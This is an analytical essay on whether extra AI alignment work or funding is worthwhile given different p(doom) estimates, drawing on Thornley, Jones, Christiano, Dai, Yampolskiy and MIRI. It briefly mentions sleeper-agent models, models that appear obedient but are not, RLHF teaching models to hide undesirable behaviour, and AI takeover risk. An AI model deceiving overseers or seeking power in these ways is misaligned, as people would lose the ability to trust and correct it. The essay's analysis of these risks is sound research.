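Thornley imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a one in a bajillion chance that the stranger is telling the truth, where a bajillion is some absurdly large number, but the stranger points out that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. You say that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging. The stranger replies that it can't be one, because the probability of hell is 50%.

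The 50% is no reason to hand over the wallet, because it describes what will happen anyway. The decision depends on how much paying would change it. If the stranger is honest, paying raises the chance of heaven from 50% to 100%, but the chance of honesty is one in a bajillion, so the expected change is half of one in a bajillion. Multiplied by ten bajillion people, that is five people saved from hell on average. The case is a mugging because this makes paying look like a good deal. The same trick can work when the danger is real. In the philosophical dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub asks for a pint, citing plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it.

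Thornley nevertheless thinks that an individual's chance of averting doom is high enough to take seriously, because the outcome is still "really up-in-the-air" and nobody is more than about four degrees of separation from the presidents and company heads who will influence it. The point about separation is weaker than it sounds. If each of four people in a chain has a one in ten chance of persuading the next, the message arrives one time in 10,000, and at one in a hundred it arrives one time in 100 million. The person at the end may still do nothing useful with it. People who want AI to advance faster are also just as close to those leaders. Even so, these chances are far higher than one in a bajillion.

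Some readers thought that hardly anyone makes the mistake Thornley describes. One LessWrong commenter wrote that people who cite a high p(doom) are usually discussing what a government or society should do, and assume that a large effort could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley accepted that this assumption is uncontroversial enough to leave unstated when the subject is the world or the US government, but it is much too doubtful for that when one person is choosing a career. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* mostly avoids the mistake, since its main practical advice is that governments should regulate AI heavily.

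Another commenter argued that tiny contributions are worth making if they add up. Suppose a huge number of people each have a wallet, and each payment makes heaven slightly more likely until the last one makes it certain. Everyone should pay, but if they all followed a rule against acting on tiny chances, they would all go to hell. Ten thousand alignment researchers might likewise reduce p(doom) noticeably between them. But this works only if their chances of success are at least partly independent. In the original story, the stranger is either honest or lying, and a huge number of payments to a liar achieve no more than one. Similarly, if alignment is impossible, all ten thousand researchers will fail.

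A more awkward reply was that the stranger can only help or do nothing, whereas people in AI safety can make things worse. The commenter thought most people in the field believe some respected projects are raising p(doom) but disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone entering the field should count the chance of causing doom as well as the chance of averting it. Suppose a project has a 20 in a million chance of averting doom and a 15 in a million chance of causing it. The net reduction in the chance of doom is 5 in a million, a quarter of the first figure. If the chance of causing doom is 25 in a million, a funder should be willing to pay for the project to stop.

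### How large one person's chance might be

Thornley's post gives no number for an individual's chance, but others have tried to calculate one. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines a microdoom as a one in a million probability of existential catastrophe, so averting one saves about 8,000 living people in expectation. The post offers several models, which its own disclaimer calls "extremely naive and simple". In the main one, returns are logarithmic, and a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with no workforce at all. One more career then averts

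0.2/(N·ln 100,000)

where N is the number of people already in the field. With 350 people, this comes to 49 microdooms, or about one chance in 20,000. With 1,100 people, roughly the size of the field in late 2025, it comes to 16.

These results hardly depend on p(doom). The newcomer averts as many microdooms if the full workforce would lower the risk from 70% to 50% as if it would lower it from 20% to zero. The risk only has to be at least 20%, since otherwise the workforce could not lower it by 20 percentage points.

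"Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" proposes that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when the chance is one in a million or more, because people sensibly act on such chances all the time. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet pilots practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off, though most will never need the practice. All of the microdoom estimates above meet this threshold, but whether work meets it can depend on how the work is divided up. If a career contains 10,000 working days and averts 16 microdooms, an average day's work has less than a two in a billion chance of averting doom. It would be odd to accept the career as worthwhile but reject each day's work as a case of Pascal's mugging.

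A commenter on that post thought a probability should be judged by how well the evidence supports it. If astronomers had good observations showing that a new asteroid programme had a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, people should take that number at face value. A number that someone has more or less made up might be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Another commenter described the effect of a year of AI safety research as a product of perhaps five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten. This complaint applies to the microdoom estimates, because nobody has measured how much a workforce of 100,000 would reduce the risk.

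### The amount of risk and the share that work can remove

An older method does use p(doom). *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* presents a calculator based on an idea of Cotton-Barratt's, which asks for three estimates:

- the total existential risk from highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that people will do
- the percentage of bad outcomes that doubling the research community would avert
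- the size of that community by the time the dangerous systems arrive

Multiplying the risk of a bad outcome by the fraction of bad outcomes that doubling the community would avert gives the benefit of the doubling. Dividing that benefit by the community's size gives roughly one person's share. If one user puts the risk at 90% and thinks a doubling would avert 0.1% of bad outcomes, the doubling is worth 0.09 percentage points. If another user puts the risk at 10% and thinks a doubling would avert 10% of bad outcomes, it is worth 1 percentage point, about eleven times as much.

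According to the post, answers will probably be correct only to within a few orders of magnitude. It suggests one in ten billion as a rough benchmark. Fewer than ten billion people are alive, and together they may have a lot of influence over the future, so someone whose estimated chance is far below one in ten billion can probably find a better use for their share of that influence. Sixteen microdooms is 160,000 times the benchmark.

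We shouldn't assume that doubling the effort removes the same percentage of the risk at every p(doom). A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* proposed a fixed percentage, and suggested 5–10% over some range of effort. If the figure were 10% everywhere, doubling the effort would reduce the risk by one percentage point at a p(doom) of 10%, and by 9.9 points at a p(doom) of 99%. Extra work would then be worth most to the people most certain of doom, contrary to the claim that it is worth most when the problem is of middling difficulty. But at a p(doom) of 99%, a 9.9-point reduction raises the chance of success from 1% to almost 11%. That multiplies the odds of success by twelve, compared with 1.12 at a p(doom) of 10%. Someone who is 99% sure of doom because alignment is extremely hard has no reason to expect so large an improvement.

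The commenter also noted that if doom is likely without any alignment work, there is more probability to divide among the levels of effort at which work could make the difference. Work can lower p(doom) by at most the difference between its value with no work and its value with unlimited work. The p(doom) people usually quote accounts for the work they expect, so it lies between those two values and doesn't show how far apart they are.

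Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, builds this gap into an economic model:

risk = (1−φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, N is the number of people paying, x is how much each pays, and α is how effective the money is. Even unlimited spending leaves a risk of (1−φ)·δ₀. In the baseline case, there is a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time, spending could remove up to half of it, and spending a year's output would remove half of that part. Jones finds that people who care only about their own lives should then spend 15.8% of national income on reducing the risk every year for the ten years. If the removable share falls from a half to a tenth, they should spend nothing, even though the risk is still 1%.

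The risk and the removable share affect the answer only through their product. A 1% risk that is half removable therefore justifies the same spending as a 10% risk that is one-twentieth removable. Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including risks of up to 2%. In 33% of them, the best policy was to spend nothing. Allowing risks of up to 10% reduced that figure to 13%, so spending nothing was still best in some simulations with risks above 2%. The model covers every kind of AI catastrophe, including malicious use, and treats spending as a decision for society as a whole.

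### The same p(doom), different credences

For alignment, the removable share depends on how people divide their credence between the easy, intermediate and hopeless scenarios. Suppose success is certain if alignment is easy, 50% likely if it is intermediate and impossible if it is hopeless, and that extra work makes a difference only in the intermediate scenario. Extra work then has its maximum value for someone who is sure of the intermediate scenario. For anyone else, its value is that maximum multiplied by their credence in the scenario.

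| Easy | Intermediate | Hopeless | p(doom) | Value of extra work (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 15% | 0% | 85% | 85% | 0% |
| 5% | 20% | 75% | 85% | 20% |
| 0% | 30% | 70% | 85% | 30% |
| 75% | 20% | 5% | 15% | 20% |

The first two rows give numbers for the earlier case of two funders who share a p(doom) of 50% but disagree about extra work. The person with 20% credence in the intermediate scenario and a p(doom) of 85% should pay the same amount for extra work as the person in the last row, whose p(doom) is 15%.

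In this model, p(doom) sets a ceiling on the value of extra alignment work. As a percentage of its maximum, that value can't be more than twice the probability of doom or twice the probability of survival, whichever is smaller. At a p(doom) of 50% the ceiling is 100%, at 15% or 85% it is 30%, and at 99% it is 2%. Because this is only a ceiling, a moderate p(doom) doesn't guarantee that the work is worth anything.

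The slope of the odds formula, which is proportional to p(1−p), gives the same result. If effort and steepness are the same in every scenario,

average of p(1−p) = P(1−P) − variance of p

where p is the chance of success within a scenario and P is the overall chance. For the person with credences of 10%, 80% and 10%, this is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, or 80% of the maximum of 0.25. For the person split evenly between easy and hopeless, the variance is 0.25 and nothing is left. Anyone who argues that extra work must be valuable because p(doom) is near 50% has left out the variance.

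For extra work to be valuable in the intermediate scenario, it must also be able to change the 50% chance. If God decided the outcome by flipping a coin, the chance would also be 50%, but no amount of research would affect it.

### Why the averages mislead

Moorhouse's post on point estimates gives an example of how this error can enter a calculation that multiplies importance by tractability. A mastermind devises two puzzles. One pays $1,000, but you have less than a 0.1% chance of solving it in an hour. The other pays $1, and you have more than a 99% chance of solving it in an hour. The mastermind tosses a coin to choose which puzzle to put in a box, and you have to decide whether the box is worth an hour of your time.

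If the chances of solving the hard and easy puzzles are 0.1% and 99%, the average reward for a solution is $500.50 (the post misprints this as $5,000.50) and the average chance of success is about 49.6%. Multiplying these averages gives $248. But the hard puzzle is worth an expected $1 and the easy one 99 cents, and you are equally likely to face either, so the box is worth just under $1. Multiplying the averages overstates its value by a factor of about 250 because the large reward is available only when the puzzle is almost impossible.

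The same thing happens to the person who gives 50% each to easy and hopeless. If importance is the remaining chance of failure and tractability is k times the chance of success, as in the odds formula, then importance is 0 and tractability is k when alignment is easy, while importance is 1 and tractability is 0 when it is hopeless. The averages are 1/2 and k/2, and their product is k/4, the same value that someone sure of the intermediate scenario would get. Multiplying the averages therefore assigns the maximum value to work that is certain to achieve nothing. For the people in the table with 20% credence in the intermediate scenario, this method gives a figure about two and a half times too high.

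The error can also make extra work look less valuable than it is. If the risk is greatest in worlds where few people are working on it, importance and neglectedness are high together, and multiplying their averages gives too low a value. A funder therefore needs to know why a given p(doom) is high.

### Four reasons for a high p(doom)

Someone might expect doom because alignment is unsolvable, because few people are working on it, because little time remains, or because developers will not use the solutions that exist.

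If alignment is unsolvable, extra technical work on it can't remove any of the risk and is worthless, though gaining time or preventing the development of dangerous AI might still be worthwhile. But a very high p(doom) doesn't show that someone thinks alignment is unsolvable. MIRI's *The Problem* states that MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. That prediction is partly about time, and someone who makes it could also think that several more decades of work would be enough.

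When p(doom) is high because too few people work on AI safety, extra work is usually more valuable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people were working full-time on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022, with 600 of the 1,100 doing technical research. Commenters pointed out omissions, including many Chinese groups, but even several times that number would be a small workforce for a problem that might threaten everyone. In the microdoom model, growing from 350 people to 1,100 lowers p(doom) by two percentage points and reduces the value of the next person by two-thirds. The smaller field therefore has both a higher p(doom) and more to gain from another person, so a high p(doom) does not by itself imply that extra work has little value.

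Neglect doesn't always make extra work more valuable. If the success curve is steep, a field may be too small for one more person to make a difference. And if capable people have looked at alignment and left because they could find nothing useful to do, the low headcount is evidence that the problem is intractable, in which case neglect adds nothing to the value of more work.

Each extra unit of work counts for more when time is short, as in Cotton-Barratt's comparison of early and late AI, but some projects will not finish. *Timelines to what?* reports two arguments from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for expecting more impact if advanced AI comes soon. First, many more people, including world leaders, would join the effort if there were longer to prepare. Second, people can aim their work more precisely when AI is close, because they probably know which companies and countries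 will be involved.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, published in January 2026, concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if fully automated AI research is two to ten years away. Direct work has the most leverage at the short end of that range and funding at the long end, presumably because money takes time to turn into trained researchers and results. So if someone's p(doom) is high because they expect automation within two years, that could be a reason to change jobs now but a poor reason to endow a fellowship. *Are short AI timelines really higher-leverage?*, another version of the same piece, adds that the benefit of preventing a takeover also depends on how good the future would be afterwards. The scenario where work reduces risk the most might therefore not be the best one to work on.

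The remaining possibility is that people know, or will know, how to reduce the risk but don't do it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations with progressively less willingness to act. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% in Plan A, where political will is greatest, and 75% in Plan E, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The technical problem is much the same in both. Not all of the 68-point difference comes from failing to use existing solutions, since a world with more political will could also fund more research or slow AI down. But the difference suggests that another technical paper would achieve little in Plan E, because hardly anyone would be there to apply it. Greenblatt would focus on increasing political will in that situation. On these estimates, a campaign that made Plan A one percentage point more likely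 at the expense of Plan E would cut the risk of takeover by about 0.7 points, a very large effect for one campaign.

In Plan D, a small team inside an AI company has some computing power for safety work but little support from the rest of the company. Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, and thinks the company's staff and leaders are especially important in those plans. A researcher who could join such a team might do a lot of good even if p(doom) is high, but might produce methods that the company never adopts if they worked elsewhere.

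Most people who give a high p(doom) probably have several of these reasons in mind, and a single percentage can't separate them. A funder could ask how the percentage would change if the field were twice as large, if dangerous AI arrived ten years later, or if every developer adopted the best methods available. Someone whose estimate is 80% now and stays there in all three cases thinks the problem is hopeless. If the estimate instead falls to 79% with a larger field and 40% with full adoption, there is a strong case for extra work, most of which should go into persuading developers to adopt those methods.

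## If alignment is easy: would it be solved without extra work?

Extra work on an easy problem is supposed to achieve little because somebody will solve the problem anyway. Whether a donor should rely on this depends on who would solve it and how much they would have to do.

### Three meanings of "by default"

People who expect alignment to happen by default may mean that ordinary AI development will produce aligned systems with no alignment effort, that developers will succeed with the effort they already plan, or that the world's combined efforts will succeed without the next donor's money.

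A donor only needs to know whether another donation would raise the chance of success. It wouldn't if everyone else's work were certain to be enough, or if alignment took no effort, but few people are confident that it takes none. *Alignment By Default* gives about a 10% chance that researchers end up with aligned AI just by adding data and computing power and keeping whatever works.

A more common view is that the planned effort will be enough. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso (2025) argues that "the tools we have now will probably suffice", but that people should still do all the obvious things for alignment and watch for signs of trouble. Transformer reports that Garriga-Alonso then left a job in AI safety, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell accepts that safe, aligned AI is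 possible but doesn't expect the planned effort to produce it. He expects companies to build it only if regulation forces them to, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer.

The donor's question can also have a different answer for one donor than for all donors together. Suppose alignment takes 7,000 researcher-years, developers plan to do 6,000, and two charities plan to pay for 1,500 each. Either charity could safely withdraw alone, because 7,500 would remain. If both withdraw for that reason, only 6,000 remain and alignment fails.

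Work that is probably enough could still fall short. Transformer also reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If the lower estimate is right, all future alignment work combined can reduce the risk by at most eight percentage points. But each point removed would save 80 million lives in expectation, so there could still be a good case for some of the work.

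### What customers pay for

The economic argument for expecting developers to solve an easy problem is that nobody wants to buy a model that ignores instructions. Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, even calls alignment research "simply capabilities research", which patches particular bugs in the system. If so, a company has to do alignment research to have a product at all. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that economists generally accept a version of this argument for other products. Market forces give companies a reason to make their products safe, especially if they expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time.

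RLHF, the training on human feedback described earlier, is the best test case, because people worried about AI risk developed it and it then became part of commercial products. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He wanted to work on harder problems, such as how to supervise a system when people can't judge its answers, but most machine-learning researchers thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. So the team first showed that it worked. They finished their first RLHF project with language models in 2019, and colleagues later turned the method into a product OpenAI could sell.

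Christiano thinks someone else would have done the work, and writes that this became "increasingly overdetermined" as RLHF grew more useful. Oliver Habryka, replying to Christiano's post, disagreed. He argued that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system by the time ChatGPT came out, and that Anthropic didn't count because many of its staff had come from the same group. Christiano answered that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have done this or something equally good. Habryka didn't find that convincing, because Schulman was also motivated by safety.

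Habryka's other evidence was Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft put into its Bing search engine in 2023, apparently without RLHF. It behaved so badly that Habryka called it "economically unviable". This is good evidence that RLHF mattered commercially, but it may support Christiano more than Habryka on who would have developed it, because a rich company with an aggressive chatbot has both a strong reason and the money to find out how to fix it.

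The two mainly disagreed about harm. Habryka thought RLHF had made ChatGPT a success and so drawn perhaps $10 billion into AI, bringing dangerous systems closer by something like 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano estimated that the whole ChatGPT release brought them closer by one to four weeks. But replaceability reduces both the benefits and the harms, so it is inconsistent to say that the benefits depended on the early work while the harms would have happened anyway. If others would have developed RLHF a year later, the early work is responsible for only a year of its benefits and a year of its harms.

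Christiano concedes that the safety researchers "could have just waited" for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on something suited to small models. Most of the more ambitious methods that were meant to follow RLHF didn't work well on models as small as GPT-3, and Christiano had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about a hundred. But Christiano also thinks that it's hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems without first implementing the basic solutions, and that implementing them teaches people how to get complicated ideas working in practice. Early work on an easy problem is then worth roughly as much as the head start it gives people working on the next one.

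### A cheap fix can go unused

Customers only punish failures they notice. They will complain about a model that insults them, but a model that looks obedient and isn't may sell just as well. Customers also don't suffer the harm a product does to other people, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield give as one reason market forces may not be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The harm from human extinction would be spread across everyone, and no one would survive to hold a company liable.

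Economic models give mixed results on whether markets lead companies to invest the right amount. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products based on it. Competition generally makes the sellers invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the provider may invest too little because it isn't fully paid for the benefits its safety work creates. The paper considers risks like toxicity and misinformation, not takeover, but the provider's possible underinvestment is discouraging for alignment, because most alignment work has to happen at the company that trains the model. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds that private investment in AI capacity can be greater than is good for society, but also constructs a case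 where more of it would make people better off.

*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* separates alignment work that developers are likely to do from work they may skip. A "windfall" is alignment work that also makes a better business, as RLHF did. A "tax" is work that costs more than the less aligned alternative, such as checking for sleeper agents (models that behave well until something triggers them) or stopping a system from gathering resources and power when that would be profitable in the short term. Alignment could be technically easy and still include some taxes, and a company in a close race may treat even a small tax as waste. For example, delaying a release for more tests risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

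Suppose there is a reliable alignment fix that delays each release by two weeks. Five companies are building systems that could take over, and each has a 95% chance of applying the fix. If their decisions are independent and one omission is enough for a catastrophe, the chance that all five apply it is only 77%. Persuading each company to be 99% reliable would raise this to 95%, a gain of 18 percentage points without any more alignment research.

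The planned effort may also shrink. *There should be more alignment driven startups* says that OpenAI never gave its safety team the resources it had promised. According to a report that the AI Now Institute republished with critical comments from the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, Anthropic has amended a core safety principle as competition has grown. Khlaaf is not arguing for more alignment research, since her main complaint is that Anthropic had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms. But a donor who stays out because developers have promised to do the work is relying on promises that developers can change.

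Developers who apply the fix can still use it to train a system to pursue the wrong goal. At the easy end of the scale in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Martin worries mainly about reckless developers, misuse and institutional mistakes. A system might honestly and accurately pursue a crude target, such as raising a company's stock price, because somebody trained it to.

### Paying for work a laboratory would have done

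Even when alignment needs more work, a particular grant may add little or none. Suppose a donor gives an outside group $1 million for ten researcher-years of work on better human feedback. An AI company had planned to do eight of those researcher-years itself, but drops the project when it hears about the group's work. The grant then adds only two researcher-years, because the company would have done the other eight anyway.

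In the earlier example, alignment might take anything from 1,000 to 1,000,000 researcher-years and people are expected to do 10,000. Each extra researcher-year then raises the chance of success by about 14.5 in a million. The donor thought the grant would raise that chance by 145 in a million, but it raises it by only 29 in a million. Each one-in-a-million improvement therefore costs about $34,500 instead of about $6,900. A project that no company would take on is a better use of the money if it does more than a fifth as much good per dollar as the donor first expected from this grant.

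The expected loss would be the same if the company had an 80% chance of doing the whole project rather than being certain to do 80% of it. But the grant's value also depends on how the company uses the eight researcher-years it saves. If it spends them on other alignment work that is half as useful, the grant recovers the equivalent of four of the eight and keeps 60% of its apparent value. If it spends them on making models more capable, the donor has in effect paid for that work, and the grant could do net harm.

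Displacing another charity usually wastes much less of a grant's benefit. If a second funder with similar aims would have paid for the project, the grant frees that funder's money for its next choice. If that choice is 90% as good, the donor loses only a tenth of the expected benefit. Displacing a company is a greater worry because companies can move their staff to work other than alignment, and this worry is greatest where alignment is easy and profitable.

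A donor can therefore look for research that companies have little reason to do yet. Anthropic describes two kinds of such work, training methods that are comparatively inefficient and methods that will only become useful when AI systems are more capable. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, suggested a stricter test in a 2023 talk, which a commenter quotes under a post on legible problems. The test is whether research done now would improve the plan of a laboratory that is about to build transformative AI and is already being as smart as possible about alignment.

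### Problems that leaders can see

That post, Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), extends the argument about displacement. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and are therefore unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others do so, until someone solves it. A problem is illegible if it is obscure or commonly overlooked, so that they may well deploy the system without a solution. Dai accepts that real problems lie on a spectrum between the two.

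On this account, work on a legible problem adds little safety, because the leaders would have waited for a solution before deploying anyway. It may even do harm by bringing deployment forward and leaving less time to solve the illegible problems, much as work on AI capabilities does. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, and that researchers who do so should consider moving on, since further work on that problem may be counterproductive.

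When asked for examples, Dai said that the most legible problems are the ones that actually hold up a release, such as a model that helps terrorists build bioweapons or says that it wants to cause human extinction. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate, because most readers will think that a good example isn't a problem. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists Dai's own attempts, including flaws in particular alignment proposals and dangers that arise when people and AI systems interact. Dai also suggests there that it may be more effective to convince decision-makers that there are probably important problems they can't see, so that they don't treat an empty list of known problems as permission to deploy.

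Most of the objections concern Dai's assumption that leaders will wait. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected that competitive pressure would make companies deploy a system even after somebody had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. Dai replied that the argument still applies to any problem that is likely to hold up deployment, whatever we call it. That keeps the argument valid, but it may then cover very few problems.

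Whether work on a legible problem does good or harm can depend on how likely leaders are to wait for a solution before they deploy. Suppose that if they would wait, solving the problem a year sooner raises the risk by three percentage points, because others lose a year for work on illegible problems. If they would instead deploy with the problem unsolved, having the solution cuts the risk by five points. The work then does more good than harm if the chance that they would wait is below 62.5%. These numbers are made up, but someone who thinks companies are reckless should worry much less about helping them with obvious problems than someone who thinks they are careful.

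A different commenter called Dai's model "far too simplified" and discussed the case that had prompted the post, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic. The commenter argued that without Carlsmith's help, the document describing how Anthropic's models should behave would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, because no company would slow down over a mediocre document. The commenter also thought that problems are often easiest to solve when they have just become legible, since researchers can then run experiments on them, so the work may be less neglected but much more tractable.

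Christiano's defence of RLHF gives another reason to work on legible problems: solving them can be a necessary step towards solving illegible ones. Dai acknowledges this but would ask whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. One commenter disagreed with the defence and thought that progress on legible problems often makes illegible ones worse, mainly citing RLHF. Training a model to give answers that people like can teach it to hide what they wouldn't like.

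Some readers found Dai's point obvious, and one thought that many safety researchers already followed it. If so, they and Dai all want to work on problems that laboratories would otherwise miss, but disagree about which problems those are. Dai thinks leaders will keep missing certain philosophical questions. Many researchers who work on current models think the same leaders are also missing technical problems, or that the philosophical ones will become obvious as AI improves. A donor can't decide what to fund by asking whether alignment is easy, because an easy problem that nobody in charge has noticed may be a much better use of money than a hard one that every laboratory is already working on.

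### Where the money would go instead

If developers will solve alignment, the risk of people misusing aligned AI remains. Suppose misalignment has a 16% chance of causing a catastrophe, and misuse has a 4% chance if misalignment hasn't already caused one. If the chance from misalignment falls to 1%, preventing misuse becomes only about 18% more valuable, because the future it protects is more likely to exist. But misuse goes from being the smaller problem to being much the larger one, so funding should shift toward preventing it.

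Garriga-Alonso's list of what to do next includes preventing bioterrorism, stopping anyone from becoming "God-Emperor Forever", and preventing economic incentives from destroying what people value. It also includes the welfare of animals and digital minds. The list omits global health and poverty because Garriga-Alonso expects economic growth to solve them, as long as power isn't too concentrated.

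Companies have some reason to prevent misuse, since it embarrasses them and may bring regulation. They have less reason when the victims aren't their customers, as with non-consensual intimate images, an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and even less reason to limit their own power. A donor who moves money to these problems is therefore less likely to pay for work that developers would have done anyway.

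## If alignment is hopeless: is extra work wasted?

Most people who sound hopeless about alignment think that nobody will solve it in time, but few think it is unsolvable, so a funder has options other than giving up.

### Three kinds of impossibility

Alignment is impossible in principle if no method could make a much more capable system reliably pursue what people intend. No amount of effort would then be enough in the threshold model. *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* compares humans in such a world to chimpanzees, who could not have controlled us even if they had created us.

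A weaker claim is that alignment is impossible with present methods. Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this claim in a *Written statement* (2023) to the US Senate. He wrote that people will lose control if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current understanding, because developers "grow" these systems through training and see only trillions of numbers when they look inside. If he is right, more of the same research might be useless, but work on a different way of building AI, or on understanding the current way much better, could be worth a great deal.

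Alignment may also be impossible in the time left. The same statement says that MIRI remains hopeful that alignment is solvable in principle, perhaps through several generations of research, but that "time seems to be running short". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports a related complaint from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake.

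Money might still help a lot when the obstacle is a lack of time. *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a post from before ChatGPT that its author no longer endorses, guesses that the world was spending $100 million a year on alignment and that progress rises with the square root of spending. Spending $2 billion a year would then make progress about 4.5 times faster, so five years would achieve what would otherwise take 22. If dangerous AI were five years away, that would be enough to solve alignment in time if it needed another 20 years of work at the old pace. It would not be enough if alignment needed another century, unless people also delayed dangerous AI.

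### Yampolskiy's argument and the main reply

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made one of the best-known arguments that nobody can control a superintelligent system, even in principle. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car takes the order literally and stops in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it waits until it can stop safely. Under "aligned" control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next services. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without being asked, because exercise would do them good.

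Yampolskiy argues that none of these gives people both safety and control. A system that follows orders literally will follow dangerous ones, and it can't follow every order, since nothing can obey the command "Disobey!" Letting the system use more of its own judgement may prevent accidents, but it leaves fewer decisions to people. Yampolskiy also draws on results from theoretical computer science, such as Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can examine every possible program and always tell correctly whether it behaves in a given way. So no test can sort all possible AI systems into safe and unsafe.

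The main reply is that developers don't have to judge every possible program, because they can choose to build one they can judge. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, but a program that only counts to ten clearly will. The order to disobey is also less of a problem than it looks, because even an excellent human assistant couldn't obey it, and we don't conclude from this that human assistants are uncontrollable.

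Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that showing nobody can align AI perfectly is not enough to show that doom will follow, because people may only need to get close enough. Two people's values would probably differ even after both had thought about them for a very long time. A future controlled by an AI whose values were at least as close to yours as another person's might therefore be no worse for you than one controlled by that person.

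The first reply helps less with current AI, because developers don't write a neural network's program and so can't simply choose one that is easy to judge. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore more convincing as a warning about present methods than as a proof that alignment has no solution.

Some theoretical work could be valuable even if alignment is impossible, because it could prove this. A commenter on the post about futility reports that Yampolskiy has also said such a proof would be useful, and suggests that people would then spend more on banning dangerous AI and on surviving alongside it. But the proof would have to rule out even good-enough alignment in the systems people plan to build. Companies already sell imperfect systems, so a proof that perfect alignment is impossible would probably not persuade them to stop.

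### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI is the clearest example of an organisation that lost hope in alignment research but stayed interested in AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky realised that such a system might not share human values, and MIRI turned to the problem now called alignment. By its own account, MIRI concentrated on mathematical foundations from 2013 and began a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In 2020, its leaders became pessimistic about whether their own research, or anyone else's, would succeed in time.

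In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would take priority over research. It thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent extinction. It had also been surprised in 2023 by how seriously the public and politicians took the danger. MIRI still considered its policy work very unlikely to save the world, but it judged extra effort more valuable there than in research because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

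MIRI explained later that year that its objective is to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Until they agree, MIRI wants governments and companies to install an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt dangerous projects if they later decide to. The main way to do this is to control computer chips, because the most capable systems are very hard to build without large numbers of expensive chips. Bourgon asked the Senate to support a registry of advanced AI chips and to explore an international alliance that would keep these chips in a limited number of monitored data centres.

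*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's governance team, compares four possible futures. In one, countries build an off switch and then halt. The others are a national project that seeks unilateral control over AI, light regulation like today's, and a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's work. The paper finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except the halt. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which drafts a deal to halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without such risks.

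MIRI's post *Announcing* (2026), which introduced its daily news service AI StopWatch, lists an op-ed calling for a global halt and six new papers from the governance team. Later in 2026, MIRI commented on Coxon's resignation and on calls from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown.

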